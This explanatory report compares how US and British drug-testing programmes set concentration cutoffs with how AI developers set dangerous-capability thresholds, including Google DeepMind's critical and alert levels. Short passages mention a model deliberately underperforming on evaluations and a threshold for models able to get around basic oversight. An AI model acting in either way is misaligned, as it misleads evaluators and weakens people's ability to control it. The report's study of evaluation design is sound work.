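# Cutoff Concentrations in Drug Testing and Thresholds for Dangerous-Capability Flags in AI Evaluation

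## How a concentration or a score becomes a positive

A drug test measures the concentration of a substance in a sample, usually urine. The result is positive if the concentration is at or above a chosen cutoff and negative if it is below.

AI companies make a similar reduction. A company tests a new model for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It then compares the results with a threshold, which is the level of a capability, or of a score representing it, at which the company says it will act. Crossing the threshold counts as a flag.

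The US government issued its first mandatory guidelines for drug testing federal employees in 1988 and has revised them repeatedly since. The first AI company policy built around thresholds appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Whether AI evaluation can borrow from drug testing depends on how a cutoff works, and a single urine sample can illustrate most of that process.

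### One urine sample, from the cup to the report

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the rules for testing federal employees. Its *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023) estimates that agencies send laboratories about 275,000 urine specimens a year. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.85* requires laboratories that test transport workers to use the same cocaine cutoffs. HHS also authorises saliva tests, which have separate cutoffs, but Lockridge (2026) reports in *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting* that trucking fleets still could not use these tests to meet federal requirements in November 2026.

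The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the part of HHS that oversees the federal programme, publishes worked examples for the doctors who review results. In one case from its *2024 Medical Review Officer (MRO) Case Studies* (2024), a laboratory reports cocaine metabolite in a donor's urine at 1,200 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per millilitre (ng/mL). The case begins with the laboratory's report, but federal rules specify the steps that must have come before it.

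The donor urinates in private into a single-use container and hands it to a collector, who needs at least 45 millilitres and takes the urine's temperature within four minutes. With the donor present, the collector pours at least 30 millilitres into a bottle marked A and at least 15 into a bottle marked B, then seals both. SAMHSA's *MRO Guidance Manual* (2024) explains that the custody form sent with the bottles carries the same identification number as their seals, so that the laboratory can tie its result to the right person. The laboratory tests bottle A and keeps bottle B in case of a dispute.

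The laboratory tests for benzoylecgonine, cocaine's main metabolite (a substance the body makes from the drug), rather than for cocaine itself. According to *Cocaine and Metabolite*, by Mayo Clinic Laboratories, cocaine stays measurable in urine for less than a day and benzoylecgonine for up to five days. A test for cocaine alone would miss most people who had used it earlier in the week.

The laboratory first runs a screening test, which is fast and cheap. It is usually an immunoassay: the laboratory mixes a little urine with antibodies that react to a group of similar molecules and measures the strength of the reaction. The screening cutoff for cocaine metabolite is 150 ng/mL. HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026), the yearly notice of cutoffs, left that figure unchanged in March. If the reading is below 150, the laboratory reports a negative and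 stops. If it is 150 or more, the sample goes on to further testing.

Technicians also run samples of known content beside the real ones. Every screening batch must include one sample with no drug in it, one 25 percent above the cutoff and one 25 percent below it. For cocaine metabolite, the last two are 187.5 and 112.5 ng/mL. The laboratory has to show that its test can distinguish samples just above the cutoff from samples just below it on that day and with those chemicals.

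The 1,200 ng/mL sample is well above the screening cutoff, so the laboratory takes a fresh portion from bottle A for the confirmatory test. This test uses mass spectrometry to identify one molecule by its mass and the masses of its fragments, and to measure its concentration. The confirmatory cutoff is 100 ng/mL. A laboratory may report a positive only if the sample reaches both cutoffs.

In another SAMHSA case, the confirmatory test finds 120 ng/mL, and the laboratory reports a positive even though this is below the screening cutoff. The screening immunoassay may read higher than the true amount of benzoylecgonine because its antibodies can also respond to related molecules. A laboratory that screens with a technique specific to benzoylecgonine must use 100 ng/mL at both stages.

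The laboratory sends the result and the concentration to a medical review officer, a licensed physician with no financial interest in the laboratory. The physician must contact the donor before telling the employer anything. In the 1,200 ng/mL case, the donor denies using cocaine and says a doctor applied it as a local anaesthetic before examining his throat. He produces the medical record, and the doctor confirms it, but the procedure took place ten days before the test. SAMHSA notes that at the federal cutoffs, urine generally stays positive for two or three days after use, a period called the detection window. The American College of Medical Toxicology's *Interpretation of Urine Analysis for Cocaine Metabolites* (2012) gives a longer estimate for the same cutoffs, most probably within five days. Ten days is well outside both, so the physician reports a positive.

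HHS forbids the reviewing physician to tell the employer the concentration, so the employer receives the same report, "positive", for a donor at 120 ng/mL as for one at 10,000 ng/mL. A donor who disputes the result has 72 hours to ask for a second laboratory to test bottle B.

### What "negative" means

HHS defines a negative specimen as one that contains no drug or metabolite, or contains it at a concentration below the cutoff. The report does not distinguish the two, so urine that tests negative may still contain a drug.

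Laboratories can measure drugs at concentrations well below the cutoff. HHS distinguishes three quantities. The limit of detection is the lowest concentration at which a laboratory can identify the substance. The limit of quantification is the lowest at which it can accurately establish both the identity and the amount. The cutoff is a chosen decision point. Federal laboratories must document how accurate their confirmatory test is at 40 percent of the cutoff, a level of 40 ng/mL for cocaine metabolite, even though they report that concentration as negative.

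Other laboratories use different cutoffs. ARUP Laboratories (2024) lists a positive cutoff of 50 ng/mL for benzoylecgonine in a test for medical purposes only, and Mayo Clinic Laboratories can quantify the metabolite down to the same level. A urine sample containing 80 ng/mL would be positive at ARUP and negative in the federal programme, without either laboratory having made a mistake.

Even the federal programme doesn't apply the cutoff when a second laboratory tests bottle B. That laboratory only has to find the metabolite, at any concentration it can reliably identify, because the first laboratory has already applied the cutoff and the remaining dispute is about whether the substance was there.

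A lower cutoff lengthens the detection window, the time after a dose during which a person tests positive, because the concentration falls as the body clears the drug. The window also varies by drug, and SAMHSA puts the range for urine at several hours to two weeks.

### Two kinds of false positive

A false positive is a positive result for someone who does not have the condition being tested for, and a false negative is a negative result for someone who does. Both definitions depend on what counts as the condition, and in drug testing there are at least two candidates. The condition could be that the urine contains benzoylecgonine at or above the cutoff, or that the person used cocaine without authorisation. If a donor took cocaine and gives a sample at 80 ng/mL, below the cutoff, the negative result is correct if the condition is the concentration, but a false negative if the condition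 is unauthorised use.

False positives divide in the same way. Sometimes the specimen did not contain the substance. In one SAMHSA case, the first laboratory reports 10,786 ng/mL of benzoylecgonine, far above any cutoff, but the second finds neither benzoylecgonine nor any sign of tampering in bottle B. SAMHSA sees no apparent reason for the discrepancy, and the physician cancels the test. If the first laboratory made the error, for example by mixing up samples, its result was a false positive of this kind.

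In other cases, the substance is present for an innocent reason. Another donor's sample contains methamphetamine at 1,250 ng/mL, five times the confirmatory cutoff, because he had been using a decongestant inhaler. Methamphetamine has two mirror-image forms, and some nonprescription inhalers contain the l form. The physician requests a further analysis, learns that over 95 percent of the methamphetamine in the urine is the l form, and reports the result as negative. The laboratory had measured the concentration correctly, so a more accurate instrument would have given the same misleading result.

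Whether a positive result is excused depends partly on rules. A valid prescription turns a laboratory positive into a reported negative, so a donor with codeine at 17,340 ng/mL and a prescription for back pain is reported as negative. The physician may not accept food as an explanation, although SAMHSA acknowledges that someone who ate brownies containing marijuana could test positive for it, and donors have long claimed that they did so unknowingly. The natural reading of the rule is that HHS would rather leave some truthful people with a positive than let others use the same explanation falsely, since chemistry alone cannot distinguish deliberate from accidental consumption.

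Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The base rate is the share of the people tested who have the condition. The predictive value of a positive is the probability that a positive result is correct, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the test. A reference standard is the best available method of finding the truth, and testers count a test's errors against it. Mass spectrometry can be the reference standard for an immunoassay but not for the question about conduct, which is why the federal programme ends with a physician's review.

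### How developers test a model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in an area where its help could lead to severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the usual areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.

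The cheapest evaluations are question sets, also called benchmarks. One of the Forum's examples, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, contains questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for what an attacker might want to know. The score is typically the percentage of right answers. Agent tasks are more demanding because the model gets tools and a job to finish. In SWE-bench, for instance, the model must try to repair real faults in published software, and developers have used the benchmark as a rough guide to how well a model can act on its own. Automated tests like these run quickly, but the Forum warns that they often give an incomplete picture.

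Slower methods involve people. In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists work with the model directly and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. In a trial with human participants, researchers might ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is the uplift, or how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other available tools.

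All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms, whereas a urine sample can be tampered with by its donor but cannot change its own result.

The Forum describes a sequence much like screening and confirmation. A developer first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, mostly on benchmarks. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers check whether the model removes a bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most attackers, such as skill at the laboratory bench. If they can identify no remaining bottleneck, they simulate a large part of the attack. The Forum adds that developers often run these stages in parallel or go back and forth between them. A more basic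 difference from drug testing is that a benchmark and a trial with novices measure different things, so someone has to argue that the benchmark result is a sign of what the trial would show. In the laboratory, the mass spectrometer measures the same molecule that the immunoassay targeted, in urine from the same bottle.

Most dangerous-capability thresholds are written descriptions of a capability. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", for example, are capabilities at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When METR surveyed twelve companies' policies in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in nine of them, and only xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark numbers. At the other companies with thresholds, people have to judge whether a model's scores, taken together, show that it has the capability described.

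Crossing a threshold commits the developer to act. All twelve policies provided for safeguards on how people may use a model, and eleven provided for stronger protection of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. Nine set conditions for holding back a release and eight for halting development, typically when a model has a dangerous capability before adequate safeguards are in place.

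The terms for drug-testing errors apply fairly well to AI evaluation. A false positive is a flag on a model that lacks the dangerous capability, and a false negative is a dangerous model that no evaluation flags. The two kinds of false positive also have rough counterparts. A model may do well on a question set because the questions were in its training data, so the score overstates its ability. Or it may know the answers, but an attacker could have found them just as easily in a library, so the score is accurate but provides little evidence of uplift.

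Drug testing's methods for setting a cutoff are harder to apply to AI evaluation than its terms are. The federal cocaine cutoff relies on a known molecule, a physical unit, hundreds of thousands of samples a year, and an instrument that can check the first result against a second. A developer choosing a threshold may have none of these. The question is therefore which rules for setting a cutoff also work for an AI score, and which depend on facts that only drug testing has.

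## How drug-testing programmes choose a cutoff

A good cutoff is high enough that laboratories can measure it reliably and innocent people rarely reach it, but low enough that people who took the drug stay above it for a useful time. A wide range of cutoffs meets these conditions for some drugs, but when no single cutoff does, the programme has to add a second test or rely on the reviewing physician.

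When HHS changes its panel, the list of drugs and cutoffs that federal laboratories must use, it weighs how common a drug is, the state of the science, what laboratories can do, and the costs and benefits to agencies. It gives no formula for turning these factors into a cutoff, but its notices since 1995 follow a fairly regular order of work, and the reasons for individual cutoffs are often specific.

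### The order of work

A drug-testing programme first decides what a positive result has to show. The federal programme aims to deter and detect illegal drug use, so its cutoffs have to separate people who took a drug from people who breathed someone else's smoke or ate a poppy-seed bagel. A positive result does not have to show that the donor was impaired.

The next task is to find the lowest concentration that every laboratory can measure reliably. In 2004 HHS considered testing hair, saliva and sweat as well as urine. It wrote in the Federal Register (2004), the government's daily journal of rules and notices, that some of the cutoffs industry groups had suggested seemed to reflect what only one or two laboratories could do. HHS wanted every laboratory to measure accurately below a cutoff as well as above it, because a laboratory that cannot measure accurately just below the cutoff cannot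 show that a sample was above it.

The choice of cutoff also has to account for innocent exposure. Researchers feed volunteers poppy seeds, or seat them among people smoking cannabis, and measure the highest concentration that results. A cutoff above that peak rules out the innocent cause. When the peak overlaps with the concentrations found in actual drug users, the programme can test for a different molecule that only the illegal drug produces.

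The programme also checks how long use stays detectable, because a cutoff that excludes every innocent cause is no use if users drop below it within hours. Suppose the concentration in urine starts at C₀ and halves every h hours. It reaches a cutoff c after h × log₂(C₀/c) hours. With a half-life of eight hours and a starting concentration of 9,600 ng/mL, a donor stays above 300 ng/mL for 40 hours and above 150 ng/mL for 48. Halving the cutoff adds one half-life to the detection window, whatever the dose. Actual concentrations fall less regularly, partly because drinking water dilutes urine, but the calculation shows why a much lower cutoff may add only a little time.

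The programme has to repeat this reasoning for two tests and make the two cutoffs compatible before publishing them. HHS reviews the scientific literature and consults laboratory heads, reviewing physicians, makers of test kits and other agencies. It takes its proposal to a Drug Testing Advisory Board and allows a period for public comment. Since revising its guidelines in 2023, HHS has issued the panel as a separate yearly notice so that it can change a cutoff without rewriting the guidelines.

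A new cutoff takes time to come into use after it is published. For the cutoffs it announced in 2008, HHS allowed at least 12 months for manufacturers to modify their test kits and obtain any clearance they needed, a month for laboratories to validate the kits, and two to three months to test the laboratories with samples of known content.

### Why the second cutoff is often lower

HHS reissued the current urine panel in March 2026. All the concentrations are in ng/mL.

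| Drug or metabolite | Screening cutoff | Confirmatory cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis metabolite | 50 | 15 |
| Cocaine metabolite | 150 | 100 |
| Codeine and morphine | 2,000 | Codeine 2,000; morphine 4,000 |
| Hydrocodone and hydromorphone | 300 | 100 each |
| Oxycodone and oxymorphone | 100 | 100 each |
| 6-acetylmorphine (from heroin) | 10 | 10 |
| Phencyclidine (PCP) | 25 | 25 |
| Fentanyl | 1 | Fentanyl 1; norfentanyl 1 |
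| Amphetamine and methamphetamine | 500 | 250 each |
| MDMA (ecstasy) and MDA | 500 | 250 each |

In the cannabis row, the confirmation cutoff is lower than the screening cutoff because the two tests measure different things. The body turns THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, into several related substances. The target of the test is one of these, an acid, but the screening antibodies also react to the others, as happens with cocaine metabolite. A sample that screens at 50 ng/mL may therefore contain much less than 50 ng/mL of the acid. Mass spectrometry measures only the acid, so if the cutoff were 50 ng/mL at that stage too, many samples from people who had used cannabis would test negative.

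A laboratory whose first test detects only the marijuana metabolite THCA must use a cutoff of 15 ng/mL at both stages of testing, just as it must use 100 ng/mL for cocaine metabolite. A urine sample with 30 ng/mL of THCA and little of the related metabolites could therefore test negative at a certified laboratory that screens by immunoassay with a higher cutoff, but positive at another that screens with a more specific method.

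The screening and confirmatory cutoffs can be equal when the screening test's antibodies have little else to react to, as with phencyclidine. Morphine is the only drug whose confirmatory cutoff is higher than its screening cutoff. Its confirmatory cutoff was raised to 4,000 ng/mL because of poppy seeds. Raising the screening cutoff to match would keep some codeine positives from reaching confirmation, because the two drugs share a screening test and codeine's confirmatory cutoff is still 2,000 ng/mL.

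### Opiates: from 300 to 2,000

When the federal programme began, HHS adopted the armed forces' cutoff of 300 ng/mL for opiates, the group that includes morphine and codeine. According to HHS's *Changes to the Testing Cutoff Levels for Opiates* (1995), the aim was to have the best chance of detecting possible heroin use, since the body breaks heroin down into morphine. But doctors also prescribe morphine and codeine, and poppy seeds can contain both. At 300 ng/mL, someone who had eaten an ordinary amount of poppy seeds could test positive.

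HHS gathered results from January 1992 to March 1993, covering about 1.1 million samples at five laboratories and some 317,500 samples reviewed by three groups of physicians. The physicians had overturned 87 percent of the opiate positives. That figure probably overstates how many of the donors were innocent, because one of the physicians' reasons was that they had found no clinical evidence of heroin use, and a lack of needle marks does not prove that a positive came from poppy seeds. Even so, a positive result that physicians overturn this often does very little to distinguish drug use from innocent causes.

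The laboratories had reported 7,294 samples positive for codeine, morphine or both, and 5,931 of them contained less than 2,000 ng/mL. Raising the cutoff to 2,000 ng/mL would therefore remove about four in five positives. The worry was that the higher cutoff would also miss heroin users.

To deal with that, HHS turned to 6-acetylmorphine, a metabolite that no substance other than heroin is known to produce. Laboratories had tested 848 of the opiate positives for it and found it in 16. Of those, 14 had morphine above 2,000 ng/mL, so the higher cutoff would have missed two of the 16 proven heroin users. Sixteen people is a small sample on which to base a national rule. 6-acetylmorphine also disappears within a few hours of use, so the test could have missed most of the heroin users in the sample.

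HHS set the cutoff for 6-acetylmorphine at 10 ng/mL because that was the lowest concentration laboratories could consistently identify and measure. HHS did not need a higher cutoff to rule out innocent exposure, because there was none.

Five of the 22 commenters opposed the higher opiate cutoff because they said it would miss people misusing prescription painkillers. HHS agreed that it would miss a few, but adopted it in 1997 because it judged that reporting far fewer positives that physicians would only reverse was worth the risk. HHS had planned to start using the new cutoff in May 1998, but kit makers could not supply enough modified tests in time (Federal Register, 1998). SAMHSA sent laboratories special samples to check that they could handle the new kits, and moved the start date to December 1, 1998.

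In 1997 HHS told laboratories to test for 6-acetylmorphine, a marker of heroin use, only when a sample contained more than 2,000 ng/mL of morphine. Later data showed the marker in samples with less morphine, so HHS revised the rule in 2008 to require laboratories to test for it in every sample they tested for opiates and to let them report it on its own.

The 2,000 ng/mL cutoff did not end the poppy-seed problem either. The reviewing physician still had to find clinical signs of illegal use before calling a codeine or morphine result between 2,000 and 15,000 ng/mL positive. In 2023 HHS removed that requirement and raised the confirmatory cutoff for morphine to 4,000 ng/mL. Two commenters had asked for that cutoff in response to the 1995 proposal, and HHS had refused it in 1997.

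The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2025) explains the reasoning in a proposal to align the transport rules with those of HHS. HHS reviewed feeding studies and found morphine above 4,000 ng/mL only after people deliberately ate at least 15 grams of raw or unwashed poppy seeds, an amount the volunteers described as barely tolerable or worse. It concluded that no realistic diet would produce a positive. HHS left the codeine cutoff at 2,000 ng/mL because it knew of no realistic diet that would reach that level either, but the armed forces raised theirs to 4,000 ng/mL in March 2024 (Curtis, *Department of Defense Changes Codeine Cutoff Rate*, 2024).

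Using data from four laboratories, the Department of Transportation counted about 1,782 morphine results between 2,000 and 15,000 ng/mL among 6.8 million tests in 2023. Under the proposal, the 899 results below 4,000 ng/mL would no longer be positive for morphine. The other 883 donors would need a legitimate medical explanation to get a negative result, whereas previously they would have received one unless a physician found signs of illegal use.

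For saliva, HHS handled the same problem by adding a second threshold instead of raising the cutoff. It kept the confirmatory cutoff for codeine and morphine at 15 ng/mL and set the second threshold at 150 ng/mL, above the highest concentration that researchers had seen an hour or more after volunteers ate raw poppy seeds. If a result falls between the two and the donor blames poppy seeds, the physician reports a negative unless the donor admits illegal use. This is an exception to the usual rule against accepting food as an excuse.

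### Cannabis: the second-hand smoke experiments

HHS lowered the cannabis screening cutoff from 100 to 50 ng/mL in 1994. Secondhand smoke is the most important innocent cause of a positive cannabis test, and researchers have tested its effect directly.

In *Passive Inhalation of Marijuana Smoke* (1987), Cone, Johnson and colleagues put five men in a small unventilated room for an hour a day on six consecutive days, with the smoke of either four or 16 cannabis cigarettes. Positive urine tests were infrequent or absent with four cigarettes, but with 16, all of the men absorbed significant amounts of THC and passed its metabolites in their urine. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would put up with that much smoke without noticing it.

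Cannabis has become much stronger since then, so Cone, Bigelow and colleagues (2015) ran a new experiment, *Non-Smoker Exposure to Secondhand Cannabis Smoke*. Six smokers and six non-smokers sat in alternating seats in a sealed chamber. Two of the three sessions had no ventilation, one with cannabis of 5.3 percent THC and one with 11.3 percent. The other used 11.3 percent cannabis with the ventilation on. The researchers then collected the non-smokers' urine for up to 34 hours and screened it at four cutoffs.

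No non-smoker tested positive at a cutoff of 100 or 75 ng/mL, but one test was positive at 50 and several were at 20. The highest concentration of the acid metabolite that mass spectrometry measured in any non-smoker was 57.5 ng/mL, nearly four times the federal confirmatory cutoff. Ventilation reduced exposure substantially. The study predicted that positives would be rare and would occur only in the hours just after exposure, under conditions where the exposure was obvious.

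Second-hand smoke can therefore raise a non-smoker's result to around the federal cutoff of 50 ng/mL, but not to the old cutoff of 100. A programme determined never to report a bystander would choose a cutoff of 75 or more. A cutoff of 20 would be hard to defend in any programme that punishes people for a positive result. The experiment also had only six non-smokers, too few to show how high an unusually susceptible person's result might be.

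Someone who knowingly spent an hour in a smoke-filled car has been unwise but has not used cannabis, so the argument that nobody could miss such exposure does not quite address their objection. The Department of Transportation notes that, under the transport rules, the physician may not accept passive exposure as an explanation. The cutoff is therefore that donor's only protection, and in saliva testing it does not fully protect people who have eaten poppy seeds.

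### Cocaine and amphetamines: a longer window

HHS, by contrast, lowered the cutoffs for cocaine and amphetamines. In 2004 it proposed reducing the cocaine metabolite cutoffs from 300 to 150 ng/mL for screening and from 150 to 100 ng/mL for confirmation. For amphetamines, it proposed reducing them from 1,000 to 500 ng/mL for screening and from 500 to 250 ng/mL for confirmation. HHS adopted the lower cutoffs in 2008, and they took effect in October 2010.

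The main purpose of lowering the cutoffs was to detect drug use for longer afterwards. By the half-life arithmetic, halving a cutoff extends the detection period by one half-life, and lowering it from 150 to 100 extends it by a little over half of one. HHS expected the change to identify 10 to 20 percent more samples with cocaine metabolite and 5 to 24 percent more with amphetamines. It also expected people to be more reluctant to use drugs if they knew they could be caught for longer.

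HHS could propose lower cutoffs because laboratories had improved. Variation between laboratories had been shrinking since 1990, and certified laboratories had shown that their methods were accurate and precise down to 40 percent of the existing cutoffs. Every new cutoff was at least half the old one, and so within that range. The old cutoffs had therefore been higher than laboratories needed for accurate measurement.

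HHS gave less attention to innocent exposure. Its 2004 Federal Register notice has one sentence on the subject, with one reference, stating that the lower cutoffs should not lead to more claims of passive exposure. Some commenters asked for a fuller scientific rationale. HHS replied in 2008 that it had no evidence that the change would make it more likely to identify a non-user as a drug user, and that a donor could always challenge the result with the reviewing physician. This lack of evidence is weaker support than the cannabis experiments provide, because they tested the effect of passive exposure directly.

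Three commenters objected to the lower amphetamine screening cutoff. Two expected higher costs and more false positives at the screening stage from over-the-counter medicines. The third described a laboratory where some customers already used the lower cutoff. That laboratory found no more confirmed positives than at 1,000 ng/mL, only more samples that failed to confirm. Its customers may not resemble federal employees, but its results show the risk of lowering a cutoff, which is that the extra screening positives cost money without catching anyone.

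Even with a cutoff, very high concentrations of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, both common decongestants in cold medicines, could lead a laboratory to report methamphetamine that was not there. In its 2004 proposal, HHS therefore kept a rule that a sample positive for methamphetamine must also contain some amphetamine, which the body makes from methamphetamine. As with heroin and 6-acetylmorphine, testing for a second molecule allowed laboratories to make a distinction that they could not make with a cutoff alone.

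### Fentanyl: a number fitted to the instruments

HHS considered testing for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, in 2015 but decided against it because dealers mostly sold it mixed with heroin, and the test for 6-acetylmorphine would usually detect the mixture. That stopped being true as fentanyl spread on its own. When researchers retested federal samples that had screened positive for opiates, they found norfentanyl, fentanyl's main metabolite, 36 percent more often than 6-acetylmorphine. HHS announced in January 2025 that it would add fentanyl testing, and the change took effect on July 7.

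Of the 118 people and organisations that commented, 115 supported testing for fentanyl, but there was disagreement about the cutoffs. HHS first proposed 1 ng/mL for the screening test and 0.5 ng/mL for the confirmatory test, then settled on 1 ng/mL for both.

The choice of a fentanyl cutoff drew on existing laboratory practice and on concentrations measured in urine. Laboratories testing for private employers already used screening cutoffs of 0.5 to 2 ng/mL. Among positives from private workplace testing, the median was 12.6 ng/mL and the highest value was 36,199. Patients in treatment for pain had medians of about 22 or 23. A typical positive is therefore well above 1 ng/mL, so raising the confirmatory cutoff from 0.5 to 1 should miss few additional people.

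It is hard to tell how few samples fall just below a cutoff from data that include only samples that met it. One commenter sent figures in which only 1.6 percent of samples had results below 1 ng/mL. HHS pointed out that the commenter had not given the screening cutoff, and that if it was 1 or 2 ng/mL, the laboratory would seldom have sent samples below it on for measurement.

Eight commenters thought ordinary immunoassays could not support a screening cutoff of 1 ng/mL, because laboratories would have to distinguish control samples at 0.75 ng/mL from those at 1.25 ng/mL. HHS kept the cutoff for urine, noting that a commercial test with a cutoff of 0.75 ng/mL existed. For saliva, which collection devices often dilute with a buffer, it agreed to raise the screening cutoff from 1 to 4 ng/mL and the confirmation cutoff from 0.5 to 1 ng/mL.

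Norfentanyl matters because urine usually contains more of it than fentanyl, about 5.5 times as much in one set of federal samples. In a study of patients with chronic pain, measuring norfentanyl as well as fentanyl produced 42 percent more positives. HHS wanted to screen for both. But when one test covers two substances, its antibodies must react to the second at least 80 percent as strongly as to the first, and all the cleared kits fell far short of that. HHS therefore made fentanyl the only screening target and required just a 5 percent reaction to norfentanyl.

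This requirement can change a result, even though it is small. If urine contains 0.8 ng/mL of fentanyl and 4.4 ng/mL of norfentanyl, the norfentanyl adds 5 percent of its concentration, or 0.22 ng/mL, to the screening result. The total of 1.02 ng/mL is just above the 1 ng/mL cutoff, so the sample goes on to the confirmatory test. That test finds fentanyl below its cutoff but norfentanyl well above its own, which is enough for a positive. A sample with norfentanyl alone would need 20 ng/mL to reach the screening cutoff.

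One commenter raised a more serious objection, that people might be punished for fentanyl use that had ended weeks earlier. A laboratory had reported six people with norfentanyl above 0.5 ng/mL at least a month after they said they had stopped using fentanyl, and no controlled studies showed how common this was. The evidence is weak, because people in that position have good reason to misreport when they stopped. HHS cited the available tests and the published literature to explain the move to 1 ng/mL, but it gave no figure for how long a former user stays above that level, or for accidental contact.

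In September 2025 the Department of Transportation proposed the same cutoffs as HHS, because a 1991 law obliges it to follow HHS on the minimum list of drugs and on laboratory standards. It added no argument for the fentanyl cutoff itself. It argued for testing on safety grounds, citing a rise in deaths from overdoses involving fentanyl from 5.7 per 100,000 people in 2016 to 21.6 in 2021. Those deaths are a strong reason to test truck drivers for fentanyl, but they don't support a particular cutoff, because they would be an equally strong reason to test at 0.5 ng/mL or at 5.

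### British drug-driving limits: a different purpose, a different number

All of these American cutoffs are meant only to detect drug use. British drug-driving law has two purposes, so it uses two kinds of cutoff.

In 2013 an expert panel advised the government on limits for drugs in drivers' blood. Wolff and colleagues (2013), in *Driving Under the Influence of Drugs*, looked for the concentrations at which each drug raises the risk of a crash. They recommended 5 micrograms per litre for THC, 80 for cocaine and 300 for MDMA. (A microgram per litre is the same as a nanogram per millilitre, though blood and urine concentrations are not comparable.)

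The government rejected these figures for illegal drugs. The limits that took effect in England and Wales in March 2015 were 2 micrograms per litre for THC, 10 for cocaine and 10 for MDMA. Ministers wanted zero tolerance and set the limits above zero only so that a driver could not blame accidental exposure. For most medicines they kept the panel's risk-based figures, such as 550 for diazepam, a sedative, and 80 for morphine. A patient over the limit has a defence if he took the medicine as directed and was fit to drive.

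Amphetamine fitted neither group, because people take it illegally and doctors also prescribe it. The panel had recommended a limit of 600 micrograms per litre of blood. The government chose 250, which is above a trace amount but does not correspond to a measured level of risk.

The limit for MDMA fell by a factor of 30 between the panel's report and the regulations, although the evidence had not changed. The panel was looking for the concentration that makes a driver dangerous, while the government wanted the lowest concentration that proves he took the drug. Better chemistry would not make these concentrations the same, so a programme cannot choose its cutoff until it has decided what the test is for.

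### What the procedure relies on

All of this depends on testing for a known molecule. A laboratory can add a measured amount of benzoylecgonine to clean urine and check whether its instruments read the right number. But a cutoff set for one molecule doesn't apply to another. Tablets sold as MDMA often contain a different stimulant, such as dipentylone, which the MDMA test isn't designed to detect. That may be one reason federal laboratories found MDMA in no more than 0.002 percent of samples in each year from 2021 to 2023. HHS suspected that over a quarter of those positives were dummy samples that agencies had sent to check the laboratories.

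The procedure also requires people whom researchers can expose to a known dose. Volunteers ate the poppy seeds and sat in the smoke. Patients wearing fentanyl patches also received known doses, and their urine concentrations averaged 32 ng/mL at the lowest dose and 137 ng/mL at a dose about eight times higher. Researchers cannot give volunteers street fentanyl for a year and then time how long they take to test negative, so the fentanyl cutoff lacks evidence of that kind.

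Finally, someone has to list the innocent causes of a positive result, and the list is only as good as the experience it is based on. The federal programme used a cutoff of 300 ng/mL for years before the physicians' reversals led HHS to raise the opiate cutoff. HHS now considers eating a large helping of unwashed poppy seeds too unrealistic to allow for, although the Drug Enforcement Administration warned in 2019 about unwashed seeds from online sellers. A cause that nobody has studied has no influence on the cutoff, and a donor who tests positive because of it will find that very hard to prove.

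## How AI developers choose a threshold

An AI developer chooses a threshold by working backwards from a harm to a test result. It describes a scenario, such as criminals breaking into company networks, and then the capability a model would need to make that scenario much more likely. It picks evaluations as proxies for that capability and decides which results would count as reaching the threshold. It also leaves a margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capability and models improve between tests. Each of these steps has a counterpart in drug testing.

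| Step | AI threshold | Drug cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent a scenario of severe harm | Show that the donor took the drug |
| Target | A capability described in words | A molecule |
| Test | Question sets, simulated attacks and trials with people, all standing in for the capability | An immunoassay, then mass spectrometry of the molecule itself |
| Decision | A score fixed in advance, or a judgement on all the evidence | A concentration |
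| Margin | Below the dangerous level | Above the levels that innocent exposure produces |

A developer sets its trigger below the level of capability it considers dangerous, to catch a model early, so it will sometimes flag a model that is still harmless. HHS did the opposite with morphine, setting the cutoff above any level a realistic diet produces, to protect people who had not taken the drug.

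### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026), which identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each critical capability level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

A model reaches Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". For cyberattacks, it must provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm on the same scale. In both cases, the baseline is a world without generative AI. A tentative level for manipulation covers models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. A model reaches one of the two levels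 for AI research if its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other if it can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Version 3.1 added lower thresholds called "tracked capability levels". The weapons level covers models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Another covers models so good at working out their own situation and getting around basic oversight that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" in deaths or dollars, so the two weapons levels are separated only by the choice of adjective.

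Google runs a full assessment against these levels before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations" built around specific threats. Google gives the model tools and computing time to match the systems outsiders are likely to build with it. For later versions of the same model, Google first looks at general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and repeats the full assessment only if the version seems to have gained capabilities that matter.

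A model could pass a critical level between two full assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. The alert is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is called the safety buffer, and its proper size depends on how fast models improve.

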